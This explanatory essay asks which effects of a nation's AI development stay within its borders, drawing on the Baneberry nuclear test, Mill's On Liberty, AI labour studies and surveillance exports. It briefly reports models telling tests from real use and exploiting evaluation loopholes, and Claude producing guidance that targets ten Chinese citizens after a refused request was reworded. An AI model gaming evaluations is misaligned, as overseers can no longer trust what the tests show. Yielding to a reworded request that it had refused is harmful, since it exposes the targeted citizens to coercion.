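# Which effects of a nation's AI development stay within its borders

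## What it means for an effect to stay within a country

Governments make most of their decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) separately, including whether to fund it, which uses to allow, where to put data centres, and who is responsible when it fails. Some of the consequences affect the country's own residents, while others help or harm people abroad who had no part in the decision. A government that calls AI an internal matter is therefore claiming that the consequences stay within its borders, which may be true of only some of them.

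The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union drew a line of this kind for nuclear weapons when they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. Article I bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water (Centre for International Law, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, 1963). It allows a state to test weapons underground on its own territory unless an explosion causes radioactive debris to be present "outside the territorial limits" of that state.

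The line was more the result of bargaining than of principle. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) recounts that the negotiators had wanted to ban every test but did not succeed. The line also covered only one kind of effect abroad, the spread of radioactive debris. A warhead perfected through underground tests in Nevada could alarm Moscow even if no debris left the United States. Article I(1)(b) did not address that effect, although the preamble listed an end to the arms race among the signatories' aims.

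### Meant to be contained, and contained

On 18 December 1970, American engineers detonated a nuclear device codenamed Baneberry at the Nevada Test Site. It had a yield of about 10 kilotons and was buried 278 metres deep, according to Terhune, Glenn and colleagues (1979), who calculated how the shock had probably opened a fissure near ground zero. Three and a half minutes after the blast, radioactive gas and dust began to escape through the fissure. The cloud rose to 8,000 feet, and 86 workers needed decontamination, according to the National Security Archive. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1989), in *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, put the release at 6.7 million curies (a measure of radioactivity), about two-thirds of what a one-kiloton explosion above ground would release. Trackers followed the debris as far as the Canadian border.

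Baneberry probably leaked because the water-soaked clay around it was too weak to hold the pressure, a buried scarp of hard rock reflected the shock, and a fault gave the gas a way up. Shallow burial does not seem to explain the leak. By the late 1980s, American testers used a rule of thumb for depth of 400 feet times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, which comes to about 860 feet for a ten-kiloton test like Baneberry. The device was buried at about 910 feet, though engineers applied the rule to the largest yield a device could produce, so the margin may have been thinner than it looks. Investigators first blamed an undetected water table, then dropped the idea. Nearly two decades after the test, the Office of Technology Assessment still called the exact cause a mystery.

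A contained effect is one that falls almost wholly on people inside the country that made the choice. Testers can try carefully to contain an effect and still fail, so their intention is evidence that the effect is contained but not proof.

Effort does help with containment. After Baneberry, the Atomic Energy Commission stopped testing for six or seven months (accounts differ) and rewrote its procedures. By the Office of Technology Assessment's count, four of the more than 200 tests that followed leaked through a failure of containment, and instruments detected radioactivity outside the test site in only two of those cases. Releases from 1971 to 1988 totaled 54,000 curies, less than one per cent of Baneberry alone. But the panel that reviewed each test beforehand sometimes misjudged the risk. Its members gave eight "A" ratings to Riola, which leaked in 1980. Before Diagonal Line, in 1971,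 the panel thought a slow seep likely but did not expect it to be detectable off site. Officials went ahead because they judged the test's objectives worth the risk, and instruments off site detected the seep.

The parties also disagreed about what counted as a crossing. The Soviet Union took "debris" to mean only particles, while the United States included gases. When American monitors collected debris in the Far East from a Soviet test of January 1965, the Soviet ambassador denied that any had left the country, and the two governments drifted into what one American official called a "gentlemen's agreement" not to publicise such leaks. In 1987, however, the State Department publicly called a Soviet test a violation, according to Papers Past's *Soviet N-test attacked*. After the Baneberry test, Canada reported debris that it thought probably came from Nevada, but it did so orally and in a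 low key. According to the American arms control official Keeny (1971), in *Memorandum From the Assistant Director of the Science and Technology Bureau*, the Canadians did not intend to protest formally or treat the event as a breach. A neighbour's silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing crossed the border.

### The argument for leaving nations alone

The claim that a country's AI is its own business rests on a short argument:

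1. A people may decide its own affairs.
2. The development of AI in a country is one of its people's own affairs.
3. So people outside the country have no say in it.

Few governments would dispute step 1. Even the test ban treaty keeps a version of it, since Article IV lets each party withdraw, "in exercising its national sovereignty", if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The conclusion is too broad, because a foreigner who criticises or advises does not take the decision away from anyone. Defenders of national choice need to exclude only compulsion. Most of the disagreement is about step 2.

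Step 2 supports the conclusion only if a people's "own affairs" are those whose consequences fall on the people deciding. If the term covers any work done on their soil, under their laws and with their money, step 2 is true of almost any AI project, but the conclusion does not follow. Baneberry was American in all those respects, and its debris still drifted north. Under the narrower definition, the location of the laboratories does not settle whether a project is a nation's own affair. The answer may also differ from one project to the next, or between using a system in a domestic tax office and selling the same system abroad.

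### Mill on self-regarding conduct

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the best-known defence of the view that an act's consequences determine whose business it is. Mill was writing about how society may treat an individual adult. Once a person's conduct harms the interests of others, society may discuss whether to interfere. If it affects nobody else's interests, or "needs not affect them unless they like", the person should have perfect freedom to act and take the consequences. Philosophers call such conduct self-regarding and all other conduct other-regarding. Mill allows others to advise and warn a person about self-regarding conduct, but not to force a change.

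Mill himself raised the objection that no person is "an entirely isolated being". A man who ruins himself also harms his dependants, contributes less to the community and sets a bad example. The Victorian critic James Fitzjames Stephen, quoted in Gray's *Mill*, put the objection more bluntly, comparing the distinction between self-regarding and other-regarding acts to one between acts that happen in time and acts that happen in space. The objection is stronger for nations, since they trade, share rivers and copy one another. If any effect abroad makes a choice other-regarding, no country has any choices that are its own, even over its school timetable.

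Mill accepted that a person's private conduct affects others, but denied that every such effect justifies interference. He thought conduct stops being a matter of individual liberty when it causes "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public. He would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but not a man simply for being drunk. When someone lives badly but breaks no duty and harms no one in particular, Mill thought society could bear the inconvenience for the sake of freedom.

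In a 1960 paper, the political theorist J. C. Rees turned this into a clearer test by distinguishing effects on a person from effects on that person's interests. Whether an act affects someone is a question of fact, and the answer can depend on how sensitive the person is, while whether it affects their interests depends partly on standards about what people may legitimately expect of each other. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff gives the example of a devout Calvinist who may suffer as much from the presence of a Catholic in town as from a blow to the face. It does not follow that the Catholic has damaged the Calvinist's interests. On Rees's reading, self-regarding conduct can affect other people as long as it does not affect their interests.

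Rees tied interests to what a society recognises, which raises the question of whose standards apply. Richard Wollheim objected that the majority's expectations would then fix the limits of everyone's freedom, which is close to what Mill was writing against. The philosopher C. L. Ten, in The Victorian Web's *The Traditional Interpretation*, adds that Mill uses "interests", "effects" and "concerns" more or less interchangeably, though Ten credits Rees with showing that Mill meant to separate effects that count from effects that don't. Deciding whose standards apply is harder between nations, because they have fewer standards in common.

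Still, the cases at either extreme are easy. Gray argues that the interests Mill thought vital were security and liberty, and these have fairly clear counterparts for a country. If one country lets software grade its school essays and the neighbours find this degrading, they are affected, but their security and their freedom to run their own schools are untouched. If a program from that country shuts down the neighbours' hospitals, it clearly harms their vital interests. A self-regarding choice, then, is one whose relevant consequences fall on the chooser alone. The cases in between need further argument to settle which of them give outsiders a rightful complaint. *On Liberty*, for example, holds that competitors who lose to an honest rival have no such complaint against that rival.

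### When the chooser is a state

An effect can stay entirely within a country and still fall on people who never agreed to it. A person who drinks too much gets the headache himself, but a state's choices affect millions of people, many of whom voted the other way or could not vote at all. Mill wrote in the opening chapter of *On Liberty* that under what people call self-government, each person is ruled "by all the rest". The 86 workers whom Baneberry contaminated were inside the border, so the treaty's debris clause did not protect them. Calling a nation's choice self-regarding may answer foreigners' objections, but the country's own dissenters may still have good reason to object.

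One of Mill's arguments for individual freedom is also weaker when applied to nations. He thought each person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, but no government knows its citizens as well as they know themselves, and its interests sometimes differ from theirs. His argument about public interference applies better. Mill wrote that when the public interferes in conduct that does not concern it, it tends to judge by its own preferences and to interfere in the wrong place. There would be reason to suspect the same of a foreign power that decided how much automation another society should tolerate.

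Mill discussed one community that had chosen for itself, the Mormons who had settled in the American desert. He disapproved of polygamy and considered it a direct breach of his own principle of liberty. Yet he denied that other communities had the right to force the Mormons to abandon it, provided that they committed no aggression on other nations, let anyone dissatisfied leave, and the sufferers had not called for outside help. An individual choosing for himself needs no right to leave, but in a community that right substitutes for the consent that some members never gave. It is an imperfect substitute, because a citizen who wants to leave needs money and another country that will admit them.

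### Contained, refusable and unrefusable effects

Dafoe's *AI Governance* defines externalities, a term from economics, as the byproduct impacts of an individual's or group's actions on others, positive or negative. A slightly narrower definition is more useful here, in which an externality is an effect on people who take no part in deciding on an activity and are neither compensated nor charged for the effect. This includes benefits people don't pay for, as when scientists publish a result that foreigners use for free.

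Dafoe advises asking what political space an externality spans and whether any institution has authority over all of it. If factory smoke drifts over the next street, one government can tax the factory or compensate the residents, but if the smoke crosses a border, no government has authority over both sides. What the receiving country can do for itself then matters a good deal, and effects can be sorted on that basis. The labels below are not standard terms.

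| Class of effect | Definition | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contained | Falls almost wholly on people inside the country that made the choice | A country raises its school starting age from six to seven |
| Refusable | Reaches another country only if that country lets it in, and it can keep the effect out at tolerable cost | A country permits a new food dye, and its neighbours can stop the sweets at customs |
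| Unrefusable | Reaches another country whatever that country decides | Farmers burn stubble and the wind carries the smoke over the border |

Refusable effects are the national version of Mill's "unless they like", and whether an effect is refusable depends in large part on what counts as a "tolerable cost". A country with food inspectors and its own confectioners can ban the dye without much trouble. One that imports nearly everything it eats may have the legal right to refuse but no practical way to use it, so for that country the effect is close to unrefusable. The classification therefore depends on the receiving country as well as the effect, and it can change as the country grows richer or more dependent. Governments also make the decision to refuse, so parents who object to the dye can't keep it out if their own ministers allow it in.

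Some activities usually have effects only within a country but occasionally affect its neighbours. Underground nuclear tests after 1970 were nearly always contained, but they carried a small probability of fallout that no neighbour could refuse, so they belong under both headings. Effects that neighbours cannot refuse may be welcome or unwelcome. They include smoke that drifts across a border, but also the drop in infections on both sides when one country runs a vaccination campaign.

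### Where in an AI project effects can begin

"AI development" covers several activities that affect the outside world in different ways. For a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide variety of tasks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*), these activities are research, internal use, release and deployment. During research, a developer designs, trains and tests the model. In internal use, the developer's own staff use it, for instance to write the company's code, before any outsider has access. Release makes it available to others, either as an online service or as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Deployment begins when somebody relies on it for a real task, such as in a hospital, a tax office or an army. A company may have one version in deployment while it researches the next.

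AI development can affect other countries even if the models never leave the laboratory. Training uses electricity and depends on chips from a world market. Published methods can spread abroad the day they appear, and a rival government may react to a project it has only heard about. A model being tested on a machine with an internet connection can reach computers in other countries. Deployment may be the most contained stage if the system only sorts domestic tax returns.

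Testing a model before release serves roughly the same purpose as the review panel did in Nevada, and it has become harder to do reliably. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. The geologists at Baneberry missed the significance of wet clay, but they did not face this problem, because the clay behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it.

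## Jobs and wages at home, and the work bought from abroad

Domestic use is the part of a national AI project most likely to stay within the country, and much of its effect on residents comes through their jobs. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond that an AI assistant helped customer-support agents at a large call centre resolve 15% more issues per hour. A company with that gain needs about 13% fewer agents if the number of calls stays the same, but as many as before if better service brings in 15% more calls.

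Wages depend on which part of the job the software takes over. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a summary of an International Monetary Fund (IMF) workshop, describes two cases. Satellite navigation took over the expert part of a taxi driver's job, which was knowing the streets. More people could then do the work, which tends to raise employment and hold down pay. Proofreading tools take over the simple part of an editor's job. The remaining work needs more skill, so fewer people do it and they earn more.

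Tax revenue and welfare spending change as well. Suppose an agent earns $40,000 and pays a quarter of it in income and payroll taxes, and the company replaces the agent with AI that does the same work for $4,000. The treasury loses $10,000 in tax. The company's profit rises by $36,000, and a 20% tax on that profit brings in $7,200, which leaves the treasury $2,800 short before it pays any unemployment benefit. These tax rates are only illustrative, but Barhoumi and colleagues warn that rapid AI adoption could have a similar effect nationally, reducing revenue from taxes on labour and increasing demand for social spending.

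### What employers have done so far

The clearest change so far is that some employers hire fewer young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month using records from the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose.

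Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these facts without claiming that AI caused them. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. Some of the divergence began during the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) has better evidence of cause, though only for one product and one kind of worker. It studied 5,414 multinational companies that already used GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, before its owner Microsoft launched the coding assistant GitHub Copilot for businesses in January 2023. Large companies tend to buy new software when an existing contract comes up for review, and these companies had fixed their review dates before Copilot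 existed, so the dates worked somewhat like a lottery. A year after a review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot cut quarterly technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people to 39, at companies that adopted it because of the review.

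That cut is large relative to hiring but small relative to employment, at less than 0.2% of the average company's workforce per quarter. Raymond and Dillon found no increase in departures, and most of the decline in hiring was among junior software engineers. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells the product. The data end in June 2025, before business versions of coding agents such as Claude Code arrived, so the estimates apply to an older generation of tools. They also don't cover the whole economy, since people these companies didn't hire may have found work elsewhere.

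Other researchers have found little or no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked large surveys on chatbot use to Danish government records. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, yet earnings and hours had not measurably changed. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, another version of the study, rules out effects larger than 2% after two years. In the United States, the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations stayed mostly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites mixed evidence, including data from 110 economies in which online job postings fell in exposed occupations relative to others, and studies that found no distinct fall in junior hiring.

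The American null results rule out mass unemployment, but they do not rule out that AI has already eliminated jobs roughly in proportion to the time it saves. Meng and Chen (2026) note in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers used generative AI for only 4 to 6% of their working hours and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2% of their hours. If employers had cut jobs to match all of that saving, employment would be only about 2% lower, which is hard to detect in survey data.

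Meng and Chen checked whether the data exclude this case. Workers save about 0.36 hours for each hour they spend using AI, so if all the saved time turned into job losses, the response would be 0.36 on their scale. When they re-estimated one of the Budget Lab's comparisons, they could not rule out responses of up to 0.39. The calculation assumes that employment responds to AI in the same way in every occupation, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after they knew the results. Still, their result is a good reason not to treat the lack of a clear effect as evidence that AI has no effect.

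### What would keep these effects at home

AI's effects stay within a country if the work is not traded, the workers did not come from abroad and do not leave, and the profits go to people who live there. Care home work mostly meets the first condition, because a worker in Manila cannot bathe a patient in Ohio. When software takes over a care home's paperwork, foreign companies lose business only if they were doing that paperwork.

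When AI changes a migrant's job, the effect can reach another country, because many migrants support family there. Murugan and colleagues estimate that money sent home from Russia makes up 37% of Tajikistan's GDP. Tajikistan's own workforce is less exposed to AI than average, but counting its dependence on Russian wages raises its exposure above average. Remittances also make up about a quarter of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and more than 80% of that money comes from the United States. These figures measure how much income depends on jobs that AI could change, but they do not forecast a fall in that income.

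Profits leave the country when the company that saves money has foreign owners or buys its AI from a foreign supplier. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much the supplier receives. Stevens, who works at the spending-management company Ramp, used its records to compare what American companies spent on freelance marketplaces and on two AI providers, OpenAI and Anthropic. For each dollar that companies cut from the marketplaces, they spent between 3 and 30 cents more on AI, so they kept most of the saving. The true cost of replacement is probably higher, because Stevens could not see what companies spent on engineers and servers to make the AI work. The 30-cent figure also rests on only one quarter's data.

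When an American company pays OpenAI, the money stays in the United States. When a Danish or Philippine company does, the purchase is an import. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026), in *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, point out that a few countries dominate the AI supply chain, which gives them an advantage in earning income from it. Barhoumi and colleagues likewise expect economies of scale in computing and data to favour a few winners. Not all of the money is profit, since suppliers spend some of it on chips and electricity. But a country without its own AI companies can automate its offices and still send part of the gain abroad every year.

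### Contact centres in the Philippines

Office work done over the telephone or internet most clearly fails the first condition. The Philippines' outsourcing industry earned $40.3 billion in 2025 and employed 1.89 million people, 1.68 million of them in contact centres and related business services, according to *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026), published by the industry's own association, IBPAP. North American buyers make up 65 to 70% of the market. If that share applies to revenue, they pay the industry roughly $26 to 28 billion a year, and their decisions about automation affect it more than anything the Philippine government does about AI.

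The country as a whole depends heavily on the industry, though less than one might infer from these numbers. AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, put the industry's 2024 revenue at 8.2% of GDP and about 64% of services exports. Only remittances brought in more foreign exchange.

Cucio and Hennig (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, an IMF working paper, estimated how many Filipinos do work that AI could change. They took an October 2022 government labour survey that included about 80,000 employed people and scored each occupation on exposure and complementarity. Exposure is how far AI's abilities overlap with the job's tasks. Complementarity is how likely AI is to help the worker rather than replace them, given the skill the job needs and its social setting. About a third of workers were in highly exposed jobs. Of these, 61% were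 in jobs that AI may complement, which left 14% of the whole workforce at risk of replacement.

Outsourcing workers, about 3% of the workforce, were in the at-risk group. But the scores describe what could happen to a type of job. "High" means only that an occupation scores above the median. The survey dates from the month before ChatGPT appeared, so it could not have recorded any job losses ChatGPT caused.

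Employers have kept hiring since then. The economist J. C. Punongbayan writes in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the contact-centre segment added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025. Punongbayan also cautions that industry totals cannot isolate AI's effect, because companies may cut some posts while adding others, and might have hired even more without AI. The industry has lowered its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million jobs to 2.14 million, but the old target would have required growth of almost 10% a year, so the change may partly correct for earlier optimism.

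Even so, employment growth has slowed. IBPAP's figures imply that it was about 8% in 2023, 7% in 2024 and just under 4% in 2025, and the association forecasts less than 3% for 2026. Revenue grew faster than employment in 2025, by about 6%, a pattern that *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) calls growth without jobs. AI could explain the pattern, but so could a shift towards better-paid services or the end of a post-pandemic boom. *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) reports that the association expects revenue of between $43.3 and $50.5 billion in 2028. The bottom of that range is barely above the $42.3 billion forecast for 2026.

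More capable AI will not necessarily bring this work back to rich countries. The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, whose work IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* summarises, argue that the result depends on what AI can do. If AI agents can do only routine work, poorer countries can add them to their own workforce, move their best people into harder jobs, and perhaps even export the results. If the agents can solve hard problems, rich countries, which have most of the computing power, specialise further in problem solving. They then need more routine work from abroad to support their growing supply of problem solvers. The article also raises the possibility that AI able to work alone for days could replace the least knowledgeable workers altogether.

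Raymond and Dillon looked for a shift of this kind among the multinationals they studied, many of which employ engineers in India. They found no sign that Copilot moved hiring there. They estimated a somewhat steeper slowdown in India than at headquarters, but the margin of error is too wide to tell whether Indian applicants did worse.

### Freelancers in Bangladesh

Freelancers feel a change in demand sooner than employees do, because each job is a new negotiation. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. They sold services such as design, programming and marketing on platforms like Upwork and Fiverr, and 21 relied on generative AI for some jobs. Sixteen thought the technology was taking work from freelancers, and 13 of those 16 used it themselves.

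AI can lower the price of a job even when a person still does the work. Israt Jahan, who sells marketing services, told Hasan that clients offer less and explain, "I can do this with AI, too." Sajjad Hossain recalled an unwritten rule among freelancers that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars. Designers now accept one to three dollars, which he blamed first on inexperienced competitors and then on design templates and AI. Some clients make a first draft with AI and pay a person only for the part they cannot finish. Hasan calls the freelancers' position an "adoption bind": each of them gains from working faster, but once competitors and clients have the same tools, the price of the work falls.

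Hasan recruited thirty people through personal networks and Facebook groups, so the sample cannot show how common this is, and only three of them described pressure on prices directly. Ramp's spending records cover the buyers in the same marketplaces. More than half of the companies that paid for freelancers in the spring of 2022 paid for none three years later. Stevens did not know where the freelancers lived, so the figures cannot show how much of the loss reached Bangladesh. Freelancers there who did lose work had little to fall back on. Eighteen of Hasan's thirty supported their families at least in part, and Gambacorta and colleagues note that informal workers in poorer economies generally have weak social protection.

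### A worked example

Suppose a country spends $10 billion a year on contact-centre work, $6 billion at home and $4 billion abroad. Companies then automate half of each, using AI that costs ten cents for each dollar of work it replaces, which is within the range Stevens found for freelancers.

| Who is affected | Change per year | Standing in the country that automates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies that buy the service, and their customers | Save $4.5 billion after paying for the AI | Customers vote; companies pay tax |
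| Contact centres at home | Lose $3 billion in revenue | Staff can vote and claim benefits |
| Contact centres abroad | Lose $2 billion in revenue | None |
| The AI supplier | Receives $0.5 billion | Pays tax on its profits there if it is a domestic company |

If the AI supplier is domestic, the country as a whole is $2 billion better off and foreign contact centres are $2 billion worse off, leaving aside what the supplier spends on chips and power. At this stage automation has only transferred money between countries. The world becomes richer when the former call workers find other useful work. How quickly they find it matters a great deal, and it probably takes longer where there are few other employers.

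The government could tax part of the $4.5 billion saving to replace the whole $3 billion lost by people at home, and the winners would still be ahead. It may not do so, but those who lost out can vote against the government. Contact-centre staff abroad have no vote in that country and no claim to its benefits. If the whole $2 billion came out of contact-centre revenue in the Philippines, where each worker brings in about $20,100 a year, the loss would equal the revenue from roughly 100,000 jobs.

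### Do lost customers count?

The foreign contact centres have suffered a pecuniary externality, a loss passed on only through prices and demand. The term also covers the higher prices other buyers pay when data centres outbid them for chips or electricity. A country can stop a product at customs, but it has no similar way to stop foreign customers from cancelling orders. If every loss that a country couldn't stop gave it a say in the decision that caused it, the Philippines could object whenever an American bank bought a chatbot.

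Economists usually treat such losses differently from pollution because each one is also somebody's gain. A bank that stops paying a contractor $1 million keeps the money, whereas nobody gains the health that neighbours lose to a factory's smoke. On this view, a tax on pollution makes an economy more efficient, while a tax on winning customers from a rival would only protect the more expensive way of doing things.

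Mill reached a similar conclusion about competition in chapter 5 of *On Liberty*. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or an examination benefits from other people's disappointment. Mill thought it better for everyone if such losses don't deter people from competing, and he gave the losers no legal or moral right to protection. In his view, society should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force, and a bank that honours its contracts and then buys a chatbot has used none of them.

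But Mill considered trade "a social act" rather than a self-regarding one, since anyone who sells to the public affects other people's interests. He defended free trade because he thought restrictions failed to achieve their purpose. A government that follows him can tell the Philippines that its contact centres have no right to American customers, but it cannot claim that automation affects only Americans. Its case depends on the claim that free competition is good for people in general, including people abroad, and that claim can be false in particular circumstances.

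The argument that gains and losses from price changes cancel out counts a dollar lost by a call-centre agent in Cebu as equal to a dollar saved by a bank in New York, though the agent almost certainly needs it more. It also assumes that people can insure themselves against losing a livelihood. In 1986 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that where insurance is incomplete, these gains and losses do not simply cancel, and some intervention could in principle make everyone better off. A poor country that depends on one export has reason to think it is in this position, because a whole country that has specialised in one service is hard to insure.

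Mill's disappointed candidate can also apply for another post and still benefits from a well-run profession. But a country whose main export collapses may have no other industry large enough to employ the people who lost their jobs or to earn the foreign currency that pays for its food and fuel.

The Philippines fits this description only partly. It has remittances and other industries, and its outsourcing companies can use AI to sell more specialised services. Gambacorta and colleagues add that poorer countries may gain from lower prices when they import services made with AI. The argument is stronger for smaller and poorer economies with fewer alternatives.

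A right to keep one's customers would also harm many of the countries it is meant to protect, because poor countries usually enter a market by undercutting someone. The Philippine industry grew partly because American companies moved work there that Americans could have done, and American call-centre workers could have claimed such a right first. Some politicians in Washington already want to restrict offshoring through the Keep Call Centers in America Bill, and Punongbayan thinks the prospect alone could lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines.

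The losses still matter, but mainly as a reason to help the workers. A call-center agent in Cebu may lose her job because her client bought a chatbot, moved the work to India or obeyed a new American law. In each case she needs training, or money while she looks for other work. If rich countries owe her that help because she is poor and has few alternatives, they owe it however she lost her job. But her need does not give her government a right to decide whether a foreign bank may automate its phone service.

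## Surveillance and censorship at home, and the tools sold abroad

Domestic surveillance looks like the clearest case of an effect of AI that stays within a country's borders, because the police, the people they watch and the law that should restrain them are all in that country. By contrast, a bank that automates its phone service can put workers abroad out of work.

Mali comes close to this description. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a surveillance platform that one consultant, probably based in Bamako, built for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number. The consultant designed it to get around a Malian law that requires a court order for some of this information. The only clearly foreign part was Claude, the AI model made by the American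 company Anthropic, which did work that would normally need a team of programmers. Anthropic banned the account when it found out, but this did not stop the platform, which already ran inside Mali on other models.

### From the camera to the police station

A surveillance system needs records of what people do, a way to search them, and officers who act on the results. In facial recognition, a model turns each face on camera into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from photographs on file. If two lists are close enough, the system reports a match. The files can be very large. In August 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang, a province in north-east China, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023, *AI-tocracy*).

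Police can use the matches to find a robber or a missing child. They can also pick out new faces at a protest and follow those people afterwards, so people who expect this may stay at home. Language models let police do something similar with text. In one Chinese case that Anthropic describes, Claude refused to write a report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After the user reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring.

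### Does surveillance reduce protest?

Beraja and colleagues tested this for facial recognition in China. They combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government purchases. They identified 28,023 of these purchases as contracts between security agencies, mostly local police, and facial-recognition companies. They compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

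Police in China bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Fast-growing cities could have both more protests and bigger police budgets, which would explain the link, so the researchers also looked at unrest driven by the weather. When people are protesting somewhere in China, local rain and thunder help determine whether protests also happen in a particular place. Purchases rose after this weather-driven unrest too, by about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

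Weather data also made it possible to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. Weather that favours protest led to more unrest everywhere, but the effect was about a quarter smaller where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition. AI that hospitals, schools and public banks had bought made no detectable difference, so the result is probably not due to well-run prefectures buying more technology and also having less unrest. Cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest either.

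Although the weather is random, the police's earlier purchases were not, and prefectures that bought more may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The main estimate is also statistically weak in some versions of the test. Even if the estimate is correct, a reduction of a quarter is much less than the ability to suppress any protest, which Dergacheva (2026), in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, calls the main danger of AI in authoritarian regimes. Beraja and colleagues themselves reject the claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

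The purchases also changed the suppliers. Two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for private customers such as shops. Police contracts bring a company money and can also bring footage for training its models. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A crackdown in one Chinese city can therefore help develop a product that police in another country later buy.

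### Systems for sale

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for such products between 2008 and 2021, collected from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, and the United States was second, with 215.

Those totals are close, but the two countries' customers differ. The researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robots and genetic products, because some countries trade more in general. On that basis, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. There was no such difference in American sales. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, by 7 to 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of unrest.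 Their purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but Chinese construction investment did not.

The effects of these systems after delivery are less clear. Elections became less free and fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Only 1 of the 21 heaviest buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 others. Beraja and colleagues think these results are better explained by governments that had already decided to increase their control, and so bought cameras and harassed the opposition at the same time, than by the cameras damaging the elections. Elections also deteriorated where such governments bought American systems during unrest, although that estimate is less precise. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems showed no clear decline.

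The data are also limited because they end in 2021, before police could use today's language models, and count all deals equally, since the researchers found prices for only about 5% of them. They also show that surveillance AI is not mainly a Chinese or authoritarian trade. About 85% of the deals had sellers outside China, and the average mature democracy signed about 18 deals, compared with 8 or 9 for the average autocracy or weak democracy. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) point out that facial recognition can benefit consumers and companies too.

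A government can refuse these systems by not buying them, and it loses little except the system itself, so by that standard the effect is refusable. But the people in front of the cameras usually have no say in the purchase. In a democracy they can campaign against it, sue or vote the government out. Purchases rise with unrest in the countries where people have the fewest of these options, and one purpose of the system may be to stop them from protesting. An exporter can truthfully say that the ministry agreed to the sale, but the people being watched are the ones who need protection.

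An exporting country could restrict such sales, though buyers may find another supplier. Of the 23 American companies in the data, three had announced their own limits: IBM's depended on the type of regime, Microsoft's covered police departments and Google's covered all governments. Software is harder to withhold than cameras. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said that some users moved to open-source models once the company's safeguards hindered them.

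### People who have left

Governments also watch people who have moved abroad. Researchers call it transnational repression when a government tries to silence its critics in other countries. Schenkkan (2025) argues in *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* that authoritarian governments now target exiles in more places than ever.

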